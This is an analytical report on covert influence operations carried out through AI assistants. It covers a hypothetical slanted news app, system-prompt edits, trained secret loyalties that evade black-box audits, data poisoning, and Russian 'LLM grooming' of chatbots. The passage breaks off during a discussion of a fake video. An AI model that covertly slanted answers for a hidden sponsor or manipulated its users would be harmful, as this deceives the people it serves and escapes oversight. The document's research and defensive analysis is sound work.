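# Covert influence operations run by AI agents inside helpful applications

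## What the threat is and the ideas needed to analyse it

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Such operations have mostly reached people through planted newspaper stories, front organisations and, later, fake accounts on social media. AI assistants offer another route, because people rely on them to search the web, summarise the news, write letters and run errands, and whoever steers the assistant influences all of that work. An embedded agent is an AI system inside an application that a person uses for ordinary tasks, with memory and the ability to act. The threat arises when such an agent also serves a sponsor, meaning a person, company or state whose aim the user does not know.

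In a hypothetical case, a woman who runs a small haulage firm uses an app that sends her a news briefing every morning and helps her write. The briefing reports changes in fuel duty before her trade association does, and the drafts save her an hour a day. In the autumn her country's parliament will vote on whether to renew trade sanctions against a neighbouring state, and the app's output is slanted on that one question. The briefing tends to put stories about what the sanctions cost exporters near the top, and to place stories about why parliament imposed them lower, cut them to a line or leave them out. When she asks for background, the answer is accurate but begins with the economic damage. When she writes to her member of parliament about road tolls, the app suggests a closing paragraph on how sanctions have hurt firms like hers, which she keeps because it is true.

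Nothing the app told her was false, and on every other subject it is as fair as she thinks it is. A fact-checker who read any single briefing would find little to object to. The slant is visible only as a pattern across weeks of briefings, which only she sees.

### Why hiddenness matters

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Hiding either one is enough, which matters for embedded agents. The haulier may know which company makes her app, but the operation is still covert because she does not know that the company wants something from her on sanctions.

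Military writers use a related term, cognitive attack. *Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) adopts a definition of cognitive attacks as operations "that target human minds, aiming to manipulate perceptions and beliefs", typically to affect decisions and so gain an advantage. The definition does not require technology or deceptive information, though either may strengthen an attack. Rushing and colleagues focus on the effect on judgment and treat reach or exposure as a poor substitute for it. They also separate aims that play out within minutes to days, such as confusing a commander, from aims that take weeks to years and slowly change whom people trust and what they find credible. The news app's aims are of the slower kind. The definition does not require secrecy either, so a hostile state's openly signed broadcast could be a cognitive attack without being an influence operation,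 whereas the news app is both.

The most important distinction for this analysis is between persuasion and manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes persuasion as offering someone reasons to evaluate, and manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily discover. It draws the line there because people can allow for an influence only if they know about it. Someone who knows that a newspaper supports a party, for example, reads it with that in mind. Suppose the haulier's briefing carried a notice that the neighbouring state's trade ministry had paid for the selection. Even if the articles were word for word the same, she could ask what was missing, look elsewhere or decide that she agreed anyway.

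Whether influence is exploitative can also depend on whose interest it serves. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that prompts a person to stand up. The prompt helps if the reason is a worrying vital sign, but the same prompt may be exploitative if the reason is mainly that an insurer wants compliance.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind report, treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation but not a requirement, citing work that offers counterexamples. Its core idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. This account differs from one that requires covertness on cases like the news app, which offers true and relevant points to serve a concealed aim.

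*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model that had a covert goal but was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. If the second model kept to its instructions, its behaviour fits neither of the paper's definitions well, because rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, which this model lacked, and manipulation means deliberately getting round someone's reasoning, which nobody had told it to do.

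Researchers who specifically study hidden aims use broader definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) counts any covert steering of beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists hiddenness, exploitation of vulnerabilities and personal targeting as features of manipulation, but does not require all three. For embedded agents, it is better to define manipulation broadly, as influence that works by being hidden or by exploiting weaknesses in judgment. A careful sponsor will stick to true statements, so a definition that required a trick in every message would not cover the haulier's app.

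A drawback of the wider definition is that it also covers much ordinary commercial steering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the line between manipulation and legitimate influence contentious. Researchers also disagree about the harm. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation threatens a person's autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof.

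### What turns an assistant into an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Gabriel and colleagues reserve the term "advanced AI assistant" for a system with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with what the user expects. Developers turn a model into an assistant by adding parts around it, and each part matters to someone who wants to influence the user.

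The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the application's operator gives the model and that users normally do not see. An honest operator uses it to set things like tone, length and forbidden topics. It is also the simplest place to put a hidden objective, an aim the agent pursues without the user's knowledge, because a few sentences there reach every user at once and the operator can change or delete them quickly.

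Persistent memory is the information an assistant stores about a user and reuses in later conversations. The news app records that the haulier exports, which roads her lorries use and which minister she can't stand. This makes the briefing much more useful, but it also means an agent with a hidden objective can track which arguments she warmed to. Outsiders may also be able to write to the memory, through the kind of memory poisoning that *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) examines in an agent that summarises social media every day.

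Tools are functions the model can call, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. Access is the permission a user grants to read and write in her mail, files and browser. Tools and access let the agent act as well as answer. For example, it chooses which of forty search results to open and which two to mention, and it drafts emails and may send them. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a person who hands over a task of several steps may see little of the agent's decisions or the alternatives it passed over.

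They also note that one deployed agent may combine a base model, an orchestration layer that coordinates the steps, plug-ins, a retrieval system, stored memory of the user and further sub-agents, with different contributors responsible for different parts. Five or six parties may therefore each control part of the haulier's assistant, and she has probably heard of only one of them.

### The parts of a threat model

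A threat model is a structured account of who might attack whom, with what aim, access and means, and to what effect. Security engineers write one before they choose defences, because a measure that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. Rushing and colleagues describe each side in a cognitive contest by its objectives, capabilities and costs, and they ask that objectives name the target population, the time window and the decision at stake. A threat model for an embedded agent needs finer divisions, mainly because how a sponsor gains control of the agent and how the agent then influences its user are separate problems with separate remedies.

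| Part | What it covers | The news-briefing app |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The person, company or state whose hidden aim the agent serves | The neighbouring state's government, through a front company that bought the app's developer |
| Aim | The change the sponsor wants, and by when | Weaker public support for renewing sanctions before the autumn vote |
| Access | How the sponsor comes to steer the agent | Ownership: the developer writes the system prompt |
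| Means | What the agent does to influence the user | Ordering and omitting stories, framing background answers, suggesting text for letters |
| Target | The people whose beliefs or actions the sponsor wants to change | The app's users, and through their letters, members of parliament |
| Effect | What changes, by how much and for how long | Unknown: perhaps a small shift in users' views, and some letters that mention sanctions |
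| Chance of discovery | Who could notice, and from what evidence | Low for one user; higher for a tester who compares many briefings, or an employee who reads the system prompt |

*Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in language models, includes a category that matches the methods in the table. It covers political manipulation through "selective framing, agenda setting, or suppression of alternatives", none of which requires a false statement.

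Researchers usually measure effect as belief shift, the change in a person's rating of a statement from before an interaction to after it. This measure misses the political effects that an agent with access to someone's writing can produce in that person's name without changing their mind. The haulier's letter now contains a paragraph about sanctions whether or not her own opinion has changed, and a politician who receives a few hundred such letters will reasonably conclude that small firms are angry.

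The last two rows, effect and discovery, are the hardest to fill in because a sponsor can choose an aim and a means but has to find out the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a laboratory experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. Those results are striking for such a short exercise, but they come from a single task on a single subject, and the same report describes evidence on how well AI persuades people in real-world settings as limited.

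A stronger slant has more effect but is also easier to discover. If hidden influence depends on staying hidden, exposure weakens the operation as well as embarrassing the sponsor, because users who learn of the slant can allow for it or delete the app. A sponsor who wants the operation to last therefore has a reason to keep the slant weak. That would make the operation harder to find, but would also limit its effect on any one person in any one week.

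### Where the idea came from

The worry was originally about companies. In *AI and Trust*, a September 2023 talk at Harvard Kennedy School, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that people treat online services as agents working for them, when the services are "double agents" that also secretly work for their corporate owners. He expected AI to be worse, because conversation makes an agenda easier to hide and a personal assistant needs intimate information about its user. In one of his examples, which is close to the haulier's app, a chatbot slants its explanation of a political issue towards its maker's position, or towards whichever party paid most. Schneier was extrapolating from the advertising business and had no actual case to report.

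The DeepMind report of April 2024 added hostile outsiders and influence over time to the analysis. Under the heading "Weaponised misinformation agents", Gabriel and colleagues wrote that malicious actors could exploit the frequent, personal contact between assistant and user to nudge voters gradually towards a set of beliefs. They expected such operations to be harder to detect than older disinformation campaigns, because an assistant deals with people one at a time and keeps generating new text. To support this, they cited research showing that repeated exposure to false claims makes people more likely to believe them and slower to accept a correction. Their forecast was reasonable, but the research is only partly relevant, because it concerns falsehoods and an embedded agent can also influence people with accurate material.

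In a later version of *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) named two sources of betrayal, the corporations that control the assistants and others who hack them. He classed tampering with an AI system's output as an attack on integrity, the security property that data and computation are what they should be, and ranked it above eavesdropping or disruption.

Former intelligence officers then saw similarities to their own work. Chip Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA, warned in March on SpyCast (2026), the International Spy Museum's podcast, that AI companion apps would eventually gather the personal data needed for recruitment and influence. In October 2026, another former CIA officer, Anthony Vinci, wrote *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, which compared the new AI agents of influence to a "living, breathing case officer", an intelligence officer who cultivates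 a source over months. He argued that old propaganda pamphlets were static, while an AI agent works through sustained engagement. AI operators can also try to persuade everybody, whereas the KGB concentrated on recruiting powerful individuals.

The comparison with a case officer fits in patience and knowledge of the target, but is weaker for the relationship itself. A case officer has to keep finding reasons to meet the target. The haulier opens her app every morning because she needs it, and she has already given it access to her mail.

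### Whose tool it is

Several of Vinci's examples differ from the haulier's app because a stranger approaches the target. They include fake local news sites and a company whose leaked documents describe AI personas drawing people into political conversation (the company denies deploying bots). Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) model the attacker in the same way, as a team of humans and AI that posts, reposts and likes on social media. The campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026 also fits. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. The chatbot did what these users asked, and the targets were readers who came across the posts elsewhere.

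An embedded agent targets the user of the application it runs in. The subject therefore includes any concealed aim that reaches users through their own assistant, whether a state, a hacker or a paying business partner put it there. It excludes people who use their own agents to influence somebody else, and political leans that a model picked up from its training data without anyone intending it. Such a lean may affect users' opinions just as much, and may look the same to them, but it is not an operation because it has no sponsor.

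A political party's chatbot that carries the party's name counts as persuasion as long as it is open about its aims. An assistant is harder to classify if its maker takes money to favour certain views and discloses this deep in the terms of service. A usable test from Susser and colleagues is whether the user could easily become aware of the influence if she tried to work out what was affecting her decision. A disclosure on page 40 of terms that almost nobody opens probably fails this test.

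## Sponsors who own or alter the assistant

A sponsor who controls the product has no need to break into it. The haulier's app came to serve a foreign government because a front company bought its developer, and from then on the slant was an ordinary product decision that would set off no security alarm. A sponsor can also build an app from scratch, edit the instructions of somebody else's, lean on the company that supplies the model, train the model, or pay for a place in its answers. (Outsiders who attack an honest assistant need other methods.)

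### A helpful app built for the purpose

A useful AI app is now cheap to build because the developer can rent the language model or copy a competitor's product. Users then grant the app access when they install it. Two groups of browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, illustrate this.

Two Chrome extensions put a chat sidebar beside any web page. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* reports that one had over 600,000 users and the other over 300,000. The makers had copied a legitimate sidebar from AITOPIA, so the chat worked. Each extension asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". If the user agreed, it copied the full text of their ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the address of every open tab, and sent everything to the operators' server every 30 minutes. When a user uninstalled one extension, it opened the store page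 of the other.

The larger of the two extensions carried Google's "Featured" badge, which is meant for extensions that follow recommended practices. OX Security reported both to Google on 29 December 2025. In January 2026, The Hacker News found that the larger one had lost its badge but both were still available. Neither was in the Chrome Web Store by the time SecurityWeek published *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

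The other group came to light in February 2026. Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes 30 extensions that the security company LayerX attributed to a single operation. They posed as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, or as general tools for translation and letter-writing. LayerX counted more than 260,000 users. TechRadar's *Fake Chrome AI extensions targeted over 300,000 users to steal emails* reports over 300,000 downloads and says the tools appeared to work as intended. They could also copy the text of any page a user was viewing, including pages behind a login, and 15 of them read users' Gmail, sometimes including unsent drafts.

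The AiFrame extensions were mostly an empty frame. When a user opened one, it covered the whole window with a page from the operator's server that looked like the extension's own interface. Google's store reviews the code that a developer uploads, which did not include this page. The operator could therefore change the interface and its logic at any time without submitting an update, and users would get the new version the next time they opened the extension.

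DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes a later extension that appeared to work normally but asked for more permissions than it needed. The extension also carried "dormant infrastructure" through which the operator could deliver a malicious update without asking for further permission. Two related extensions were already inserting the operator's content into every web page and putting up fake paywalls for free services.

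The documented harm in all these cases was data theft, with some fraud in the later ones. The operators controlled what their tools displayed, so they could have tried to influence users' opinions, but none of the reports describes a slanted answer or a political aim. The cases are good evidence that a stranger can get a working AI tool into hundreds of thousands of browsers, but they provide no evidence about persuasion.

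They also reveal little about whether anyone would notice a slant. Data theft leaves traces that a security researcher can look for, such as code that scrapes pages and regular traffic to an unfamiliar server. An app that slants its answers doesn't need to steal data, and the slanted text reaches the user the same way an honest answer would. Loading content from a server is not suspicious in itself, because any chatbot whose model runs in a data centre does it. An app store reviewer who approved the haulier's app would have seen its buttons and permissions but not its system prompt.

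Removal from a store may hurt an influence operation more than a theft operation. Google took down one AiFrame extension on 6 February 2025, but two weeks later the operators uploaded an identical copy under a new name, and it reached 50,000 installs. A thief can start again with new victims, but a sponsor who wants to influence the same readers for months would have to win them back.

### Someone who edits the instructions

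On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day xAI said that somebody had broken its internal policies by changing Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

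The person who made the change needed only permission to edit one piece of text, not a training run, a budget or an accomplice.

People caught the Grok edit within hours because it was crude. Someone who asks about baseball knows that South Africa does not belong in the answer. Grok also replies in public on X, so thousands of people could see the same odd behaviour and compare examples. An instruction that applied only to questions about South African farming would not have given the user that signal, and in a private app nobody else would have seen the reply. The quick discovery of the Grok edit is therefore a poor guide to how long a careful one would last.

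Colleagues are better placed than users to notice a careful edit, provided the company logs changes and somebody reads the log. Such review protects against a rogue employee but does much less against an owner, who can approve the change himself or fire anyone who objects. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders only if the company runs the published version and the slant comes from the prompt.

A later episode with the same chatbot shows that reading the system prompt may not reveal whether an assistant consults its owner's views. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI acknowledged this as unintended behaviour that emerged from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, the system prompt contained no instruction to look up his views.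 This was not an influence operation, because no sponsor was behind it.

### A provider under state pressure

A state that can fine, close or take over a company can make the company's own staff alter the assistant, so it does not need access to the company's systems. The changes can also affect users in other countries who use the company's app or apps that others have built on its model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested this by comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. *NIST's CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. These were still a minority of answers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek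 AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

CAISI found a wider gap between languages when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), which tests a newer DeepSeek model, covers capability and cost but not political narratives.

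CAISI is part of a government that competes with China over AI, and its DeepSeek announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a separate test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, found a slant in the same direction. Unlike CAISI, it reports almost the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The two tests used different questions and partly different models, which may explain the disagreement.

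An Estonian report, which StopFake summarises, comes closer to the haulier's case. When researchers asked DeepSeek about the killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, its answer was vague about the atrocity and added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". Readers could easily miss an addition like that in a news briefing.

#### The 86% figure for Alice

Ihor Samokhodskyi, who founded the research project Policy Genome, tested Alice, the assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, along with five other AI systems. He asked each system seven questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In *I tested Russia's AI*, he reports that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English.

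The study asked seven questions per language, so 86% is six answers out of seven, and one different answer would have changed the figure by 14 percentage points. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) also reports that DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of cases in Russian, which is two answers out of seven and just as sensitive to a single answer. The study is good evidence that Alice repeated the official line on well-known war topics early in 2026, but it cannot be used to estimate how often Alice does so in general.

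Samokhodskyi also made a screen recording of Alice giving a correct answer about Bucha, which named Russian forces as responsible, and then replacing it with a refusal a few seconds later. This suggests that, at least in that exchange, a separate filter checked what the model had written and removed it, because a model trained to give false answers would not have written the correct one. The recording does not show where the pro-Kremlin answers in Russian came from. They could have come from a filter, a system prompt, the training data or some mixture.

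His article goes further and concludes that Russia "has already deployed AI as a cognitive weapon". But the study's own method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says its aim is "not to prove intent or infer causality". Other sources provide some evidence of pressure. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that officials were questioning Yandex because Alice would not discuss Bucha or the legal status of occupied Donetsk and Luhansk. That year, a group of Russian investors bought Yandex's Russian business from its Dutch parent company. Less than two years later, Alice was answering such questions in Russian, mostly with the government's version. One would expect this from a company giving way to pressure, though none of these sources shows an order.

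Anyone with a list of questions can look for this kind of slant, because users who ask the same thing in the same language get similar answers. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model. Their judgment holds for evaluators who know what to ask. Testers have concentrated on Bucha and similar topics because they already know the official line on them. A slant on one country's trade sanctions would go unnoticed until somebody thought to test for it, and a user who asks in only one language has no other answer to compare with.

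### A loyalty trained into the model

The owner of the haulier's app has no reason to retrain a model, because he already controls the system prompt. Training is more useful to a sponsor who controls the model but not the applications other companies build on it, or to one who expects somebody to read the prompt. A slant trained into the model affects every product that uses it, and the companies selling those products may be as unaware of it as their customers.

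*A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The trigger can range from a single password to any conversation that gives the model an opportunity to advance those interests. The model's response can range from one fixed output to whatever it judges would best serve the sponsor. Security researchers call the simplest version, a fixed response to a fixed trigger, a backdoor.

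*AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that secret loyalties could help a small group seize power if AI systems with those loyalties were used throughout a government and its army. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also be behind a secret loyalty. It conceded that putting one into a prominent AI system unnoticed would have been very difficult at the time. The deception that developers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover, and the work took a lot of skilled labour.

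Forethought gave two reasons to expect this to change. More capable models could hide a loyalty better, and outside auditors might have weaker AI tools than the company they were checking, or too little access to the model and its training data. Also, once AI systems do most of the work of developing new models, an executive could have them insert the loyalty with few people watching, and a loyal model could then pass it on to its successor. Forethought accepted that detection would also improve, so the argument depends on whether concealment improves faster. Forethought was writing about coups, but a loyalty could get into the model behind a consumer assistant in the same way.

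#### Whether anyone can train one

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They further trained three sizes of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, on 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act, for example through political violence. In others, the user had no such views, or the views favoured a different politician, and the model refused.

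In new conversations that included both the extreme views and the target politician, the models encouraged the user about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about a different politician. Most of this precision came from the refusals in the training data. A version trained only on the encouraging examples encouraged the user in about a fifth of both kinds of non-target conversation.

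Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty by questioning the models, an approach called "black-box" auditing. They used five standard techniques, including asking direct questions and supplying the first words of the model's reply. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew the kind of conversation that triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for any technique on any of the three models was 17%, from 30 attempts.

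Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read samples of the data and rated how concerning each one was. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the top rating came from the poisoned set. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three top-rated samples did, which would still have been enough to start an investigation.

A loyalty that slanted news would give auditors many more chances to see it than the one Lamerton and Roger trained, but each instance would be much harder to recognise. It would act every time a user asked about sanctions, whereas their models acted only when a user had violent views. The training data would also be harder to screen, because a competent news summary with one argument missing doesn't stand out the way a conversation encouraging terrorism does. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated training data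 might evade monitoring. Nobody in this work has trained a model to steer opinions slowly and then measured whether auditors could tell.

Flexible loyalties also take more training examples to install than simple backdoors. In a comparison on one of the same models, a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence in response to a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach a 70% success rate.

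#### Whether auditors can find one

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of test cases. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and does not confess when asked. The most effective auditing tools used other AI models to generate many varied prompts. Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the hidden behaviour. Models trained on written documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of it, and better training against confession made auditing harder.

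*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found a similar problem with methods that examine a model's internal activity. How easily these methods exposed a behaviour depended strongly on how the model was trained, and the patterns often did not carry over from one type of model to another. A good score on test models is therefore weak evidence that these methods would expose a loyalty installed by an attacker who chose the training method to avoid detection.

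A newer technique does not require guessing what triggers the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a suspect model on examples that openly show the behaviour they are looking for, but let only some of its adjustable values change, usually between 3% and 25%. Under this restriction, a model picks up the behaviour quickly only if it already has it in some hidden form. One test looked for a known fault in a Qwen model, which sometimes pretends to have run computer code. With 5% of its values free to change, the model reached 64% of the level it reached with no restriction. The figure was zero for two behaviours it was not known to have, recommending hard drugs and lashing out at the user.

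The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from. One of the seven had a hidden opposition to AI regulation, which is fairly close to a political slant, but the model with geopolitical loyalties was not among them. The auditor still has to suspect the right kind of behaviour and be able to train the model, which rules out most users and journalists. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

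*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is more hopeful because a loyalty has to favour someone in particular. An auditor can list states, companies and executives and test whether the model treats any of them differently from comparable ones. Lamerton and Roger's results partly support this, since their techniques found nothing until they knew the beneficiary's name. But they also calculate that the search quickly becomes impractical, because every possible beneficiary needs testing in every type of situation.

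A model might also pursue its own aims rather than a sponsor's, but that would be a training failure, not an influence operation.

### Paid influence and undisclosed interests

The company that runs an assistant has commercial interests and can sell others influence over the assistant's answers. Jacob Erickson's *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (2026) describes the resulting problem for users, who trust an assistant that seems to be on their side while it serves goals that conflict with theirs. Erickson lists covert advertising and political propaganda among the possible harms. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often these harms occur.

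When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them affect what the answers said. Those commitments roughly separate a disclosed interest from a hidden one. Suppose the haulier asks her app which fuel card would suit a fleet of twelve lorries. If a labelled advertisement appears below the answer, she can see who wants her business. But if a card company has paid to come first in the answer itself and the app doesn't disclose this, she will mistake the advertisement for advice.

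A group of exporters that wants the sanctions lifted could buy the same service. Software that can insert a paid product into an answer can also insert a paid argument. The sponsor wouldn't need technical skill or ownership of the app, but it would need a willing seller, which makes secrecy harder. A sale leaves contracts and invoices, and more people know about it than about an edit to a system prompt. Outsiders might also notice if the answers changed when a campaign began. A company that adjusts its own model to earn more from advertising leaves less of a trail, because no buyer requested the change.

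The browser extensions are a real example of how much depends on disclosure, although they involved collecting data rather than steering. The Hacker News reports that in May 2025 the analytics company Similarweb gave its extension, which has about a million users, the ability to monitor their AI conversations. On 1 January 2026 it added a pop-up with full terms that made the collection explicit. This gave users a reasonable chance of knowing about it, seven months after it began. For paid influence, even a pop-up like this would be too general, because it would not show the haulier which sentence in her briefing somebody had bought.

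## How outsiders can turn an honest assistant

A sponsor who controls neither the app nor the model can try to plant material in the web pages an assistant reads to answer questions, the notes it keeps about its user, or the large part of the public web that its model learns from. A planted web page works only while the assistant keeps finding it. A false note in the assistant's memory can last until somebody deletes it, and something a model picks up in training can last as long as the model stays in use.

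### Pages planted for the assistant to find

When the haulier asks her app about a recent event, it searches the web and summarises a few of the results. A sponsor can influence the summary by publishing pages that the search is likely to return. Some of these pages contain a prompt injection, which is text that the assistant mistakes for instructions. Others just make false or slanted claims that the sponsor hopes the assistant will repeat. The Russian campaigns that researchers have studied most closely rely on such claims.

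The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material and have no connection to the Russian outlet of that name. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* puts the network's 2024 output at about 3.6 million articles on 150 domains. By 2026 the network had grown to nearly 300 sites, according to Decode39. The sites write little themselves and copy from Russian state media, friendly influencers and government agencies, Basic Thinking (2025) reports. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, names the network's founder and operator as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer from Crimea whom the European Union sanctioned in July 2025. It also says that no human has ever read most of the articles.

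The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested in February 2025 that the articles were meant for AI systems. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda.

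A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest. Basic Thinking adds that 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda articles, which shows that the chatbots had found those articles through a search. Claims repeated without a link could have come from a search or from the chatbot's training.

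#### Grooming or gaps in coverage

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) argues that NewsGuard made the problem look bigger than it is. It objects that the company did not publish its full list of questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last objection doesn't fit the published breakdown, which counts answers that debunked a claim separately, but outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard sorted the answers.

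In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. Nearly all of the citations came in answers to very specific questions, such as those about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, whose details appeared in Pravda stories and hardly anywhere else. The researchers therefore blame data voids, which are topics with so little reliable coverage that a search returns whatever is available.

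The two explanations can both be true. A sponsor who wants chatbots to cite a false story would do best to write about something nobody else has covered, so competent grooming would also produce citations mainly in data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void on purpose. But their result is evidence against the idea that a flood of articles can change answers on well-covered subjects. If a foreign government published thousands of pages about the trade sanctions, they would compete with every newspaper in the haulier's country, while an invented story about one small exporter's seized cargo would have no competition.

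Later tests also found that chatbots rarely cited the network. Journalists at the German public broadcaster NDR studied its German site, which had published over 800,000 articles in three years and took 80% of its sources from Telegram channels. Yet chatbots cited the network in response to only 2 of NDR's 30 queries, Centrum.cz reports.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published a much larger study in November 2026. It collected 31,739 answers from four AI systems to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. The answers contained 4,531 citations of sources that the centre linked to hostile states. Only 44 of these were to the Pravda network, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The assistants cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites far more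 often.

The user's language made a large difference in the NATO study. In Latvia, 34.6% of answers in Russian cited at least one such source, against 4% in Latvian. The assistants also rarely told users where the information came from, and only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on certain Russian state outlets named the outlet in the text. The centre did not show that these answers changed any voter's mind, and an answer can cite the foreign ministry without repeating a falsehood. But the figures suggest that a state with decades-old, established media gains more from those outlets than from a new network built for chatbots.

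Ordinary search engines also return planted pages, so chatbots should be compared with what a user would otherwise have read. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, of 30 questions based on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that search engines put above their results did worse than both. Google objected that such queries are rare and unrepresentative of normal use. All the questions were in English, and the NATO results suggest that English is one of the easier cases.

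#### The Talarico video

A subject can also be a data void for a few hours while reporters look into a new claim. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account about a month old posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual assault. According to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026), three large verified accounts reposted the video around 12 hours later, and it drew more than 850,000 views in its first day. Researchers at Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for fake whistleblower videos.

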